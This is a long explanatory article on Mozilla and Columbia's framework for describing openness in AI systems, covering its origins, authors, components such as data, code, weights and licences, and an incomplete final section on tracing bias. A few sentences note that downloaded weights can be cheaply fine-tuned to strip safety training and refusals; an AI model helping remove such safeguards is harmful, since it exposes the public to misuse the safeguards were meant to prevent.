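# Mozilla's Framework for Openness in AI

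## What Mozilla published and the ideas it relies on

Mozilla's framework for openness in AI is a way to describe which parts of an AI system its developer has released to the public, and on what terms. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, developed it with Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics. The current version is the article "Unpacking Open Source Artificial Intelligence: Toward a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models" in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of a professional society for computer scientists.

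On 20 August 2026 Mark Surman, Mozilla's president and a co-author of the article, presented it to a wider audience in a Mozilla blog post, *A New Framework for Open Source AI*. Surman objects that people arguing about AI treat "open" as all or nothing. He and his co-authors instead assess how openly a developer has released each part of a system, and he wants words precise enough to distinguish between different cases. For example, one company may let anyone download a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it run, but keep its training data secret, while another may publish its code but say little about how it tested the model.

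He also argues that nobody can judge safety from the model alone, because the risk depends on where it is deployed and on the filters, moderation and oversight around it. The authors decline to name a correct level of openness and leave developers, researchers and regulators to weigh the tradeoffs case by case. Treating openness as a matter of degree is something like a choice of units, which can be useful or awkward but hardly false, whereas the safety claim is about how harm happens, so evidence could count against it.

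### From an open letter to a journal article

The framework's origins go back to October 2023, more than two years before Surman presented it. Just before the British government's AI Safety Summit, Surman, Camille François of Columbia and Ayah Bdeir, then at Mozilla, drafted an open letter. Its message was that openness is the antidote, not the poison, for safety and security, as the Columbia Institute of Global Politics recalls in *Openness as Antidote*. More than 1,800 people signed it. They were answering a position with serious backers, including researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, who had published a long report a month earlier on the dangers of releasing highly capable models.

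The letter did not settle what "open" meant, and its signatories held different views. So on 29 February 2024 Mozilla and the Columbia institute held a workshop for more than 40 people, the first Columbia Convening on Openness and AI. A subgroup had written a background document beforehand to give participants common ground. According to Mozilla's *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* (2024), some participants favoured staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step, while others wanted every part of every system to be as open as possible. Some valued openness for its own sake, and others valued it as a way to expose civil rights harms or reduce large companies' market power. These disagreements probably explain much of why the framework lists the parts of an AI system without setting a required minimum, since participants could agree on a list but would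 have split over a minimum.

Two short papers from the workshop followed that spring, which Mozilla introduced in *Readouts from the Columbia Convening on openness and AI*. One was a policy memorandum on "how and why policymakers should support openness in AI". The other, Mozilla's *Technical Readout Columbia Convening on Openness and AI*, was for practitioners and sorted existing ways of judging openness into gradients, scores and pass-or-fail tests. The framework grew out of the technical readout.

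The full version, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024), sets out the whole scheme with long appendices. It was submitted on 17 May as a preprint, a paper posted before a journal publishes it. Mozilla announced it the following week in *Releasing a new paper on openness and artificial intelligence*, while officials were meeting in Seoul for another AI summit. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open source software, was then drafting a definition for AI and called the paper "a welcome addition to the process" in its post *Exploring openness in AI*. A second Columbia Convening later took up openness and safety.

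The journal article came out before Surman's post, but it is unclear how long before. Surman says it appeared "recently", and the Columbia institute calls it "newly published". The Living Library, a digest of research on governance, carried an extract by 3 August 2026. *Why Openness Matters More Than Ever* (O'Brien, 2026), the OSI's August newsletter, lists the article among new research. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, was already citing its title in spring 2026, which suggests that an earlier version was online or that he knew the article was forthcoming. The August post therefore presented existing work in a new form, while Washington was weighing restrictions on open models.

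In the journal version, François replaced Adrien Basdevant, a technology lawyer, as first author. The introduction also puts more emphasis on language. *Unpacking Open Source Artificial Intelligence* calls for a "shared nomenclature", meaning common terms for researchers, developers, policymakers and civil society groups, where the 2024 version referred more loosely to shared understandings and norms. It also adds a caveat that "AI systems" is shorthand for systems built with foundation models. The aims in the introduction are the same, in places almost word for word. The paper surveys earlier approaches, describes how each part contributes to openness, and deliberately gives no list of requirements.

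Surman's summary of the article also follows the principles of the preprint. In 2024 Basdevant and colleagues had already asked readers to examine whole systems as well as models, to allow for different forms of openness, and to treat safety as a core consideration. The scheme has roots in early 2024, so its parts may no longer fit the systems of late 2026, many of which work as agents over hours or days. Basdevant and colleagues had listed how to "future proof" their analysis for the next generation of AI among the work still to do.

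### Foundation models, weights and licences

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. The language models behind chatbots are familiar examples, and some image generators are also foundation models. The European Union's AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for roughly the same thing.

Making a model starts with training data, which for a language model is mostly text, often a snapshot of a large part of the web. The developer also designs the model's architecture, a mathematical structure with a very large number of adjustable values. During training, a program feeds the model stretches of text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error, and adjusts the values slightly to reduce it. The program repeats this an enormous number of times. The final values are the weights. Mistral-7B, one of the models Basdevant and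 colleagues use as an example, has about seven billion weights.

To run a model, a person needs its weights, code that performs the calculations, and a powerful enough machine. An open-weight model is one whose weights people can download, whatever else the developer withholds. With most closed models, customers send requests to the company's servers and get answers back, but they can't download the weights.

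The initial training, or pre-training, gives a model general abilities. A developer can then specialise the model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing the training on a smaller and more specific dataset, such as sample dialogues or worked programming problems. Fine-tuning changes the weights. It usually costs far less than pre-training, so outsiders who have the weights can do it too. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical notes without seeing the web pages used in its pre-training.

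Whether the hospital is allowed to do this depends on the licence, the legal document in which an owner states what others may do with a work. Some licences permit nearly any use, while others forbid commercial use or attach conditions about conduct. A person can therefore have a complete copy of a model on a laptop and still lack the right to build a business on it.

### Why "open source" does not carry over cleanly

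In software, the term "open source" has a settled meaning. Programmers write source code, which other programmers can read and a tool such as a compiler turns into something a computer can run. Open source software gives the public access to this code and permission to use, change and share it. The OSI published its Open Source Definition in 1998, and Mozilla has since described it as "a manifesto for a new way of building software". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists the definition's ten points. Several concern equal treatment. A licence may not discriminate against any person, group or field of work, so a licence that bars military or commercial use is not open source.

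All of this depends on source code being the obvious thing to ask for. Source code shows what the program does. Someone who dislikes a feature can edit the relevant lines and recompile the program, which usually takes few resources. Source code is also distinct from the tools used with it. As Basdevant and colleagues point out, a programmer could write proprietary code with an open source compiler, or the reverse, and it would be clear which was which.

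It is unclear what counts as the source of a model. Nobody writes the weights, and a person who opens the file finds billions of numbers with no explanation of why the model gives the answers it does. Some developers compare training to compiling. In their view, the training data and training code are the source, and a company that releases only weights is releasing a finished program. Other developers reply that people who modify models in practice start from the weights and can fine-tune them without the original data. That would make the weights the natural thing to ask for, however they were produced. Basdevant and colleagues raise both possibilities as questions and leave them open.

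Both sides have a point. Releasing a program's source code lets people both study and modify it, but with an AI model these two freedoms can require different materials. Someone who wants a model to work better in Basque needs the weights and can probably manage without the original dataset. Someone who wants to know why the model repeats a slur, or whether the developer trained it on her novel, needs the data and may learn very little from the weights.

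The difference is clearer when something has to be removed. A programmer who discovers stolen code in an open source project can delete it and rebuild. Suppose a document in a training dataset turns out to be fraudulent, or its owner withdraws consent. Basdevant and colleagues note that there seems to be no trivial way to remove its influence from the model without retraining the whole system. Deleting the document from the dataset doesn't change the existing weights, and most people who might download a large model can't afford to retrain it.

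There is now near-consensus that the software term "open source" fits AI badly. In February 2024, Axios reported in *"Open" software needs an AI rethink* that the rules and licences of open source do not map easily onto AI. A month later Stefano Maffulli, then head of the OSI and soon to be a co-author of the preprint, told MIT Technology Review (2024) that his group had identified the freedoms it wanted people to have, but that "the mechanics of how to exercise those rights are not clear." Training data was the biggest sticking point. The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, has since published a paper explaining why the term falls short. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Untangling AI Openness*, drop the term and coin "open spectrum AI". An analyst at RedMonk, a firm that follows software developers, says that code either is open source or isn't, but that AI will need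 a spectrum.

People who agree on the problem can still disagree on the remedy. Surman and his co-authors want to describe degrees of openness. The OSI accepted the same problem, but it worked out what the old freedoms require of a model and kept a pass-or-fail test. It issued version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024, five months after its own director had put his name to a framework without a pass mark. The two approaches are compatible, since a description can inform a test, but they serve different purposes. When Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026, it found that none came with the information about training data that the OSI definition requires. A test that all sixteen fail cannot help anyone choose among them. Defenders of the test would say that it is working as intended and that the companies should change their releases to meet it.

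### The authors and their interests

Sixteen people wrote the preprint, and six of them listed an affiliation with Mozilla or its offshoot Mozilla.ai. Several others worked for organisations with a stake in how people use the word "open". Yann LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, which had released the weights of its Llama models. Nathan Lambert was at the Allen Institute for AI, which released its OLMo models with their training data and code, and Merouane Debbah was at the Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi laboratory that also releases models. Maffulli's OSI was writing its own definition, and Brian Behlendorf's Linux Foundation was developing a rival scheme for grading models. Others came from Columbia, Princeton, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the philanthropic investor Omidyar Network. For the journal version, the Columbia institute names François and LeCun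 along with collaborators from Mozilla, the OSI, the Center for Democracy and Technology and Current AI, where Bdeir now works.

The group included both the head of the OSI and Meta's chief AI scientist, although the OSI had publicly declared in July 2023 that the licence of Meta's Llama 2 was not open source.

Mozilla's business does better when there are plenty of good models that no rival controls, and would do worse if lawmakers restricted them. Firefox offers Smart Window, an AI panel that sits beside the web page and runs on a model of the user's choice. In *Mozilla and Mistral*, Downes (2026) describes a September 2026 agreement that adds a model from Mistral, a French company that releases open weights, to the options. *We're building a future where AI works for you*, a page from Mozilla.ai, advertises Otari, open source software for managing requests to models from many providers,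 and Octonous, which carries out office tasks with whichever model the customer already uses. Mozilla also has a venture fund, whose managing partner attended the 2024 workshop. Mozilla's *Owners, not renters* sets out a strategy of making open AI components easier to fit together.

Surman is also a campaigner. Two months before his August post, he published a commentary in Fortune, *Mozilla President* (Surman, 2026), promoting an open source "rebel alliance" against large technology companies' hold on AI.

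None of this makes the list of parts wrong. An outsider can check whether a developer has published its training data, and the answer doesn't depend on who drew up the list. Interests are more likely to affect what the paper emphasizes. Basdevant and colleagues write on their first page that openness "must continue to be defended as a global priority", and cite a Mozilla statement in support. They tabulate fifteen possible benefits of openness, but discuss the risks mainly in the survey of earlier work and in an appendix of debated topics. The workshop's list of participants includes nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or the Centre for the Governance of AI, whose report the preprint cites as an example of the case for restriction. Yet the same appendix reports that once a developer has released a model's weights, a malicious actor can break its safety training with very cheap additional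 training, a finding that advocates of open weights might have preferred to leave out.

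## How the framework describes an AI system

Basdevant and colleagues list the components of a model, its underlying infrastructure, and the product built on top, along with three attributes that can apply to any of these parts. Someone assessing a release goes through the list and notes what the developer has made public, which produces an itemized description of the system's openness rather than a yes or no.

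### From a model to a system

The framework describes a model as datasets, code and weights, which the preprint's diagram divides into fifteen components. Four are datasets: pre-training data, fine-tuning data, test data, and preference data, which records which of several answers people liked better. Seven are kinds of code, including data-cleaning scripts and the architecture. The last four are sets of weights, which a developer may save partway through training, before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning, and in compressed form.

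Basdevant and colleagues note that some models lack some of these components, and that models which handle images may need a different list. Their appendix doesn't fully match the diagram. It has seventeen entries, including evaluation prompts and the weights of reward models, which score answers during training, but it has no entry for evaluation code. The mismatch matters mainly when counting how many components a company has released, because the diagram and the appendix will give different totals.

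The system stack includes the infrastructure beneath the model, such as chips, storage, compilers and software libraries, and the product built on top of it. The product includes the interface, usage records and the system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives with each user's message. A company that turns an open model into a chatbot might add a separate moderation filter, an interface and logs, and it can keep all of these secret even if every part of the model is public. The EU's AI Act also distinguishes a model from a system, which requires further components such as a user interface.

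People do confuse the model with the product. In *One of Silicon Valley's Most Divisive Topics*, Paris, Guo and Moon analysed 223 newspaper articles about openness in AI from the United States, France and China. One article described the app of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as "completely open-source". DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model and the code for running it, but the phone app was proprietary. Studying the weights would not have revealed what the app did with users' messages. With separate entries for model and product, the journalist could have accurately described the weights as open and the app as closed.

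### Why the weights and their licence are separate entries

Documentation, safeguards and licensing cut across both stacks, and Basdevant and colleagues call them attributes. A developer can release or withhold a component, while an attribute comes attached to components. For example, the weights are a component and the licence on them is an attribute. Basdevant and colleagues warn that some other frameworks do not make this distinction.

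This distinction matters because a person can have a component without the right to use it. As Paris and colleagues point out, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to academics case by case, under a licence that did not let them pass the weights on. A newspaper nevertheless told its readers in 2023 that Meta was giving the model away as open source software that anyone could copy, modify and reuse. When copies leaked, many people had the weights without any right to use them, and Meta filed takedown requests. Listing the weights only as "available" in an inventory would have been accurate, but it would have misled readers about what they could lawfully do with them.

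The opposite mistake is to assume that a licence on one component covers the rest. The small language model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is labelled Apache-2.0, a licence that permits nearly any use, and 1,656 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub use the model. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the 21 datasets that the model's makers say they trained it on. The model's label does not show that nine of these datasets had no declared licence, which leaves all rights with their creators, or that three had terms requiring any derivative to carry the same obligations.

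The case is fairly typical. Jewitt and colleagues traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application, and 62.3% included at least one item with no declared licence. They could study only models whose makers declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, so the rate for other models may be higher or lower. American courts have so far decided case by case whether a dataset's licence binds a model trained on it. The Apache label may turn out to be legally sound, but it is not evidence about the data.

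*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit in which 95.8% of models with a permissive label lacked the full licence text, which the licences themselves require. An assessor who copies "Apache-2.0" from a web page into the licensing entry therefore records only what the uploader typed, and the permission itself may be in doubt.

The distinction between components and attributes is clear for licences but less so for safeguards. The preprint lists system prompts both in the product layer and among the safeguards. It also counts "aligned weights" as a safeguard, meaning weights that the developer has trained further so that the model refuses certain requests. But these are also weights that someone can download. Basdevant and colleagues classify them this way because they regard safety measures as part of the system, not the model.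 As a result, the same item can be a component when someone asks whether it is public and an attribute when someone asks what it is for. This is harmless in conversation, but a formal assessment could count the item twice.

### What changed after the March 2024 readout

The framework was organised differently two months earlier. *Technical Readout* (Marda, 2024) described the dimensions that came out of the Columbia workshop as AI artifacts, documentation and distribution. The artifacts included code, datasets, weights and guardrails such as content filters. Distribution covered the licence, the user policy and the type of release, which could be open to everybody, limited to people who register, or staged over time.

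The May preprint no longer has a distribution category. Licensing became a separate attribute, and the type of release and the user policy moved to safeguards, alongside the guardrails. The March version was mostly about models, and the preprint added the system stack after workshop participants asked for hardware and firmware to be included.

Taking guardrails out of the artifacts was probably an improvement, because listing them there made safety look like a part that ships with the model. Putting the type of release under safeguards is odder. The most obvious measure of a file's openness is whether anyone can download it or people have to apply first. Treating this as a safeguard suggests that developers restrict access to protect people, when they may also do so to protect a business.

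### How open is each part?

Basdevant and colleagues say that a developer can release each category "more or less openly". With pre-training data, for example, a developer might publish the whole dataset, name the sources without supplying the text, describe the mix of languages and topics, let approved researchers see the data, or disclose nothing. It might let anyone download the weights, or only people who register. It might also keep the weights on its own servers and let outsiders fine-tune the model there, or only send it questions.

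The preprint doesn't define levels of openness, so two assessors can use its vocabulary correctly and still describe the same system differently. Suppose a company lets people download a model's weights after they give their names and accept a list of forbidden uses, and describes its training data in two paragraphs. One assessor might write "weights open, data partly open", because anyone who meets those conditions can get the weights and the company has said something about the data. Another might write "weights restricted, data closed". Paris and colleagues found a similar inconsistency in the French newspaper *Le Monde*, which described OpenAI's GPT-2 as open in one article and closed in another. The journalists weren't using Mozilla's framework, but they couldn't have used it to decide which word to choose.

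Comparing whole releases is harder still. One laboratory may publish its weights under a permissive licence but keep its data secret, while another publishes its data and code but forbids commercial use of its weights. Deciding which release is more open overall requires a judgement about which components matter more. Two releases can be ranked from the inventory alone only when one is at least as open as the other on every entry and more open on at least one.

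Basdevant and colleagues deliberately leave that weighing to the reader. But the framework also lacks levels of openness for each component, which is a gap, because a scale would not commit anyone to a view about how much openness is enough. They could have drawn on Marda's readout, which included a diagram of possible levels for each part of the stack, with a "path" linking choices that a developer has to make together. For example, other researchers can reproduce a result only if they have enough of the code, data and weights at once. They could also have drawn on a gradient by the researcher Irene Solaiman, which the preprint itself summarises and which has six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open.

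### Fifteen possible benefits

The preprint lists fifteen reasons people want openness. Several concern knowledge, since openness can make research reproducible, help people learn, and lead to unplanned uses. It can also help people build AI by bringing developers together, giving them parts to extend, and letting people train models on data that reflects their own cultures. A larger group of reasons concerns scrutiny, including audits that hold makers to account, research on bias and environmental effects, the discovery of bugs and security flaws, better tools for regulators and independent researchers, and recourse for people harmed by automated decisions. The rest are economic or practical: cheaper procurement, less dependence on one supplier, more efficient training and use, and stronger competition from small firms.

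The list grew out of ten benefits that Tiwari (2024) drew up in *Policy Readout* after the workshop. *Policy Readout* also had a table with a column of drawbacks: datasets may contain personal information, documentation may create false trust in a system, and detailed knowledge of the guardrails may help someone get around them. The preprint's appendix covers the same components but lists only what more openness "can enable". Marda's readout had taken the same approach but warned that the focus on benefits did not mean there were no risks.

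Some of the fifteen benefits follow more directly than others from releasing components. If a developer publishes its evaluation prompts, other people can rerun the tests with little else required. Recourse depends on more than release. The preprint says that closed systems offer none, which is too strong, because a law or a company's own policy can give a rejected loan applicant the right to appeal whether or not anyone can download the model. Even if every component were public, the applicant would still need somebody with the power to reverse the decision. Audits fall between these two cases. Paris and colleagues point out that auditing a large model can take more resources than any independent auditor has. They also note that advocates carried some of these benefits over from software without much evidence that they hold for AI.

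Nobel and colleagues also argue that opening a given component may serve some goals while undermining others, so a developer cannot assume that releasing every component will bring all fifteen benefits.

### What building, auditing and competing require

Mozilla's August post says that what is at stake is who gets to "build, audit, and compete". These activities require different components. Participants at the 2024 workshop wanted a guide to which components to open for a given goal, but Basdevant and colleagues left the question of which components matter for which use to later work. The table below offers a tentative answer by extending what their appendix says about the use of each component. In the table, "compete" means to train and sell a rival model without depending on the original maker.

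| Part of the system | To build on it | To audit it | To compete with its maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | Helpful, seldom essential | Essential for tracing an answer to its source | Essential, or an equivalent |
| Fine-tuning and preference data | Helpful as a pattern | Essential for seeing how the maker shaped the model's behaviour | Helpful |
| Training code | Seldom needed | Helpful | Essential, or an equivalent |
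| Weights and the code to run them | Essential | Essential for studying the model's internals, but not for testing its answers | Helpful for comparison |
| Evaluation data, prompts and code | Helpful for checking changes | Essential for repeating the maker's tests | Helpful |
| Chips and other infrastructure | Moderate amounts | Depends on the audit | Very large amounts |
| System prompt, filters and interface | Helpful | Essential for judging the product people use | The rival makes its own |
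| Documentation | Very helpful | Essential | Helpful |
| Licence | Must allow changes and the intended use | Must not forbid testing | Matters if the rival reuses any part |

Building is the easiest of the three to satisfy. With the weights, the code to run them and a suitable licence, a small company can fine-tune a model and sell a product based on it. This is a limited form of competition, since the company still depends on whoever trained the original model, and the next version may not be released on the same terms.

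The access an auditor needs depends on her question. To find out whether a hiring tool treats men and women differently, she can send thousands of invented applications to the working product, and needs no other access. To learn why it does, she will probably need the training data, the preference data and the system prompt. An open-weight release can leave her worse off than a closed product with a good research programme if the open developer publishes only the weights. The licence can also hinder her work, and Tiwari warns in a table that strict terms may deter safety research.

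Competing requires the most, and much of what it requires is beyond what any developer can release. Publishing training code, for example, doesn't supply the chips to run it on. Workshop participants said that developers may also hold back data and compute because these are expensive or legally sensitive, not because they have chosen to be closed. The claim that open models promote competition can therefore mean two things: more products built on a few companies' models, which releasing weights helps a lot, or more companies that can train their own, which it helps rather little.

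### Description without a pass mark

The choice to set no minimum, which François and her co-authors kept in the journal article, rests mainly on the view that goals differ, so a single minimum would be too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. For example, a hospital that trains a model on patient records shouldn't publish them, but its model would not qualify under a rule that required the release of training data, however much else the hospital released.

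A descriptive framework also gives people with different rules for openness a common starting point. To show how this could work, the preprint overlays the seventeen items of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework on its own list, adding what it calls a "normative" layer to a descriptive one. The Open Source Initiative's draft definition used eleven of the Model Openness Framework's components and attached licensing conditions to them.

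The objection to describing openness as a matter of degree is that it does nothing to stop openwashing, in which a company calls a system open while keeping important parts closed. Nearly every release is open to some degree. A company that publishes its weights and hides everything else can accurately say that its model is more open than its competitors' models, and without a threshold, nobody has grounds to object. The Open Source Initiative's *OSI participates in Columbia Convening on openness and AI; first readouts available* describes the organisation as "championing a binary approach", and a binary test lets it reject a claim that a model is open, as it did with Llama 2. Some of the workshop's own output supports the objection. The first recommendation in Tiwari's readout is that governments should support standardised definitions of openness as part of AI standards. A regulator that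 gives open models lighter duties, as the EU does, also has to say which models qualify.

The newspaper study gives some idea of what either approach had achieved by early 2025. Of 156 articles in English, 146 used the term "open source" for an AI system or model, and only four used "open weight" or "open weights". Of the 92 passages Paris and colleagues found that defined openness in AI, 35 referred to source code, six to weights and four to data. The sample ran to the end of March 2025, ten months after the preprint and five after the Open Source Initiative had finished its definition. About a third of the articles appeared after DeepSeek released R1 that January, when journalists could have used either. The figures combine articles from 2020 onward, so they could hide a late improvement, but they show little sign that a vocabulary or a threshold had changed how newspapers write.

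Openwashing probably becomes harder only when somebody, such as a procurement officer, a regulator or a sceptical reporter, has a reason to check. An inventory gives that person the evidence behind the quick verdict a threshold provides, and a more useful question to ask the company, namely in what respects its system is open. It would help more if developers had to fill in the inventory themselves, but Basdevant and colleagues do not propose this.

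### What a list of components leaves out

A list of components describes what a developer releases, but gives much less information about who took part in making it. The three researchers who conducted the newspaper study had also looked at what "open" means outside software. They used topic modelling, a statistical method for finding themes in large collections of text, to identify 98 concepts of openness across disciplines, which they then analysed and sorted into a taxonomy. They concluded that people should think about openness in AI in terms of actions, properties of systems and ethical objectives, and look beyond the habits of open source software.

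By that standard, Mozilla's framework covers the properties of systems best, because it is an inventory of them. It includes ethical objectives in its list of benefits. It covers actions only partly, since a licence sets out what people may do with a model once they have it, but neither stack has an entry for whether outsiders can propose changes, help choose the data, or have a say in what the developer builds next.

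The omission shows in how the benefits changed. Tiwari's readout listed promoting inclusion "through open development culture and models". The closest benefit in the preprint is giving people the tools to train models on varied sources, so that more cultures and points of view are included. The readout describes people joining the project, while the preprint describes them taking a copy and working on their own. Marda records that workshop participants had discussed adding the make-up of the developer's organisation to the framework, but the preprint's appendix lists how developers can make their process collaborative and inclusive as an unanswered question. Nobel and colleagues went further by including a "human layer" in their taxonomy and defining openness partly by how far diverse contributors are included in making a system.

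Two laboratories that release the same files under the same licence would have almost identical inventories, even if only one of them let outsiders shape its data. One might have invited speakers of a minority language to choose and correct the training text, and still accept their corrections, while the other bought its data and takes no outside changes. The documentation entry might reveal some difference, because the preprint includes information about who labelled the data and what instructions they had, but disclosing the use of contractors does not give them any influence.

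Leaving participation out of the inventory doesn't matter to a programmer who wants a model to download and adapt. But a government that funds open AI in order to include neglected communities would learn almost nothing from the inventory about whether its money had worked. The authors may be moving toward covering participation, since the Columbia Institute of Global Politics' summary of the journal article lists governance, along with data, code, weights and documentation, as something that can be open to different degrees. Participation is hard to put on a checklist, though, because it might take months of interviews to establish whether a company's consultation changed anything, while anyone can find out in a minute whether a dataset is online.

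## Training data, code and weights

A developer makes a language model by running code on text to produce weights. Each step loses information about the one before. People can sometimes extract a memorised passage from the weights, but they can't recover the whole dataset, the order in which the model saw it, or the pages that a filter removed. How much an outsider can learn about a model therefore depends on whether the developer releases only the weights or also the code and the text.

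### Four kinds of data

Pre-training data is by far the largest of the four. Basdevant and colleagues give the Pile, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma as examples, and single out Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that many developers use. Because the archive is public, researchers have been able to document the hate speech and low-quality pages in it. With a published dataset, a linguist can count the pages in Welsh, and a tester can check whether last year's exam questions were in the training text. Neither can do this with the weights alone, and asking the model what it was trained on is unreliable because it may confidently give a wrong answer.

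These datasets have grown quickly, even relative to the models. In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated on its page *Open-weight models* that training data per active parameter had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. (Active parameters are the weights a model uses for any one piece of text.) Nobody reads a dataset this large in full, so in practice opening it means that people can search it, sample it and run statistics on it.

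Fine-tuning data is much smaller than pre-training data and consists of examples of the behaviour the developer wants. Releasing it shows how the developer turned a general text predictor into a chatbot or a coding assistant. If the examples always answer medical questions by recommending a doctor, outsiders can confirm that the developer taught the model to do this, which they could otherwise only suspect.

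A typical entry in the preference data has a question, two possible answers, and a mark showing which one a person or another model chose as better. Developers use these marks to adjust a model's style, its helpfulness and how readily it refuses requests. Basdevant and colleagues report that some argue this training does not make models less useful, while other developers find that it makes models' answers less varied and their outlook narrower. A critic without the preference data could show that a model's answers are uniform, but she would have trouble explaining why, because she could not check whether raters had consistently marked down unusual answers.

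Evaluation data, the questions used to test a model, differs from the other components because publishing it can make it less useful. Outsiders can use the published questions to find gaps in the tests, but later models may also train on them and then score well from memory.

The problem may be substantial. In July 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability was between that of two closed models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares this claim with results on PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites software tools in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8, and did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. The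 gap with Opus 4.8 was smaller on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test, where GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%. Memorised questions might explain part of the difference between the two sets of results, though the tests also involve different work.

The preprint has a separate entry for evaluation prompts, the instructions that a tester adds to each question. Differences in spacing, punctuation or capital letters can change a score. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for its mathematics tests, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. If a developer published the questions but not the prompt, the developer and a sceptic could therefore report different results even if both were honest.

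### From raw text to a running model

Before training, a developer cleans the data with code that removes duplicates, filters out pages that look like spam or abuse, and splits the text into tokens, the short pieces that the model works with. A filter that discards every page containing a word from a list of slurs will remove some hateful pages, and probably also pages where the people those words target discuss them. An outsider who has only the raw web archive wouldn't know that the model never saw those discussions. She needs either the cleaned dataset or the code that produced it. With the code, she can also change the filter and see which pages remain.

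Training code implements the architecture and runs the learning process. It includes settings such as how much to adjust the weights after each error. People who have it can train a similar model on different text, or test whether some way of training makes a model memorise more. If they have the data but not this code, they can't tell whether an odd trait came from the text or from the procedure. "LLM360: Towards Fully Transparent Open-Source LLMs", which describes a set of models released with nearly everything, criticises partial releases for forcing other teams to rediscover details that the first team already knew.

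Much of the code used to train models is already public. Developers use libraries such as Transformers and GPT-NeoX for training, and others, such as DeepSpeed, to divide the work among many chips. The parts a laboratory withholds are probably its settings and its own modifications. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) argues for publishing those too. James Landay, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, points out that the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, came out of published research that other laboratories could study in detail. So did mixture-of-experts routing, which lets a model use only some of its weights at a time.

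The remaining code is used after pre-training. Fine-tuning code adapts a model to a task, and publishing it saves others the expense of working out an efficient method. Evaluation code runs and scores tests. Basdevant and colleagues cite the example of HELM, a widely respected collection of tests. When the same models were rescored for toxic language with newer scoring software, their rankings were inconsistent. Anyone repeating a test therefore needs to know the questions, the prompts and which version of the code the developer ran.

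Inference code runs the finished model. Outsiders can write their own for a well-documented architecture, and public projects such as vLLM have made models cheaper to run than they might have been with the original developers' code. If a developer publishes weights but withholds both the architecture and the inference code, the weights are almost useless to outsiders.

### The weights and their versions

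Developing a model usually produces several sets of weights. The base weights come from pre-training. A base model continues text well but follows instructions poorly, which makes it a good starting point for further training. A university could train one further in a neglected language without first having to undo another developer's chatbot training. The fine-tuned weights are closer to what the public uses, so they suit a company that wants a working assistant or an auditor who wants to examine one.

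Outsiders who have a model's weights can test it without using the developer's service, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. Its staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, ran the model on their own servers with the settings recommended by its developer, Z.ai, and checked their setup by reproducing the company's scores on two public tests. A downloaded copy also stays the same for as long as someone keeps it, whereas a company can change or withdraw a closed model. The preprint lists the retirement of old models as one reason researchers can't reproduce one another's results.

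With a model's weights, researchers can also study its internals by recording the calculations behind an answer and altering them to see what changes. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has a team whose work partly depends on this access, according to the institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* People can also alter a model to remove its refusals, which is the main argument against releasing weights.

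Compressed weights are a smaller version of a finished model. The most common method, quantization, stores each weight less precisely. A model with seven billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, 7 at 8 bits and 3.5 at 4 bits, so the smallest version fits on an ordinary laptop. Another method, pruning, removes weights that contribute little. CAISI ran an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own customers, and the two reproduced scores were also a check that compression hadn't made the model much worse. Outsiders can compress a model once they have the full weights, so it matters less if a developer doesn't release compressed weights.

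The preprint lists adapters in the same entry. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves without changing the original weights. Someone who trains an adapter to make a model write in the style of legal contracts can share it as a small file, and anyone with the base model can attach it.

A reward model predicts which answers people would like. A developer trains it on preference data and then uses its scores to fine-tune the main model, because it can rate far more answers than people could. An outsider who has the reward model can use it to fine-tune her own model. She can also compare its scores for pairs of answers, such as a blunt reply and a flattering one. The scores reflect the raters' choices, so they are a partial substitute for the preference data if the developer keeps it secret, but she can't tell from them who the raters were or what instructions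 they had.

Intermediate checkpoints are copies of the weights that the developer saves during pre-training. They are of little use in products, since each is a worse version of the final model. Researchers who study how models learn need the developer's copies, because no one can reconstruct them from the final weights and making new ones means repeating the training. In 2023 the research group EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints for each of the 16 models in its Pythia series, along with tools to rebuild the exact sequence of text used to train each model. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) cites Pythia and the group's earlier GPT-NeoX as examples of fully open models. In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI published more than 500 checkpoints from its first OLMo models.

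### Tracing a bias to its source

Suppose a researcher asks a model to write reference letters for job applicants with identical records, and the model tends to call the men brilliant and the women hard-working. She wants to know whether it learned this from its training data.

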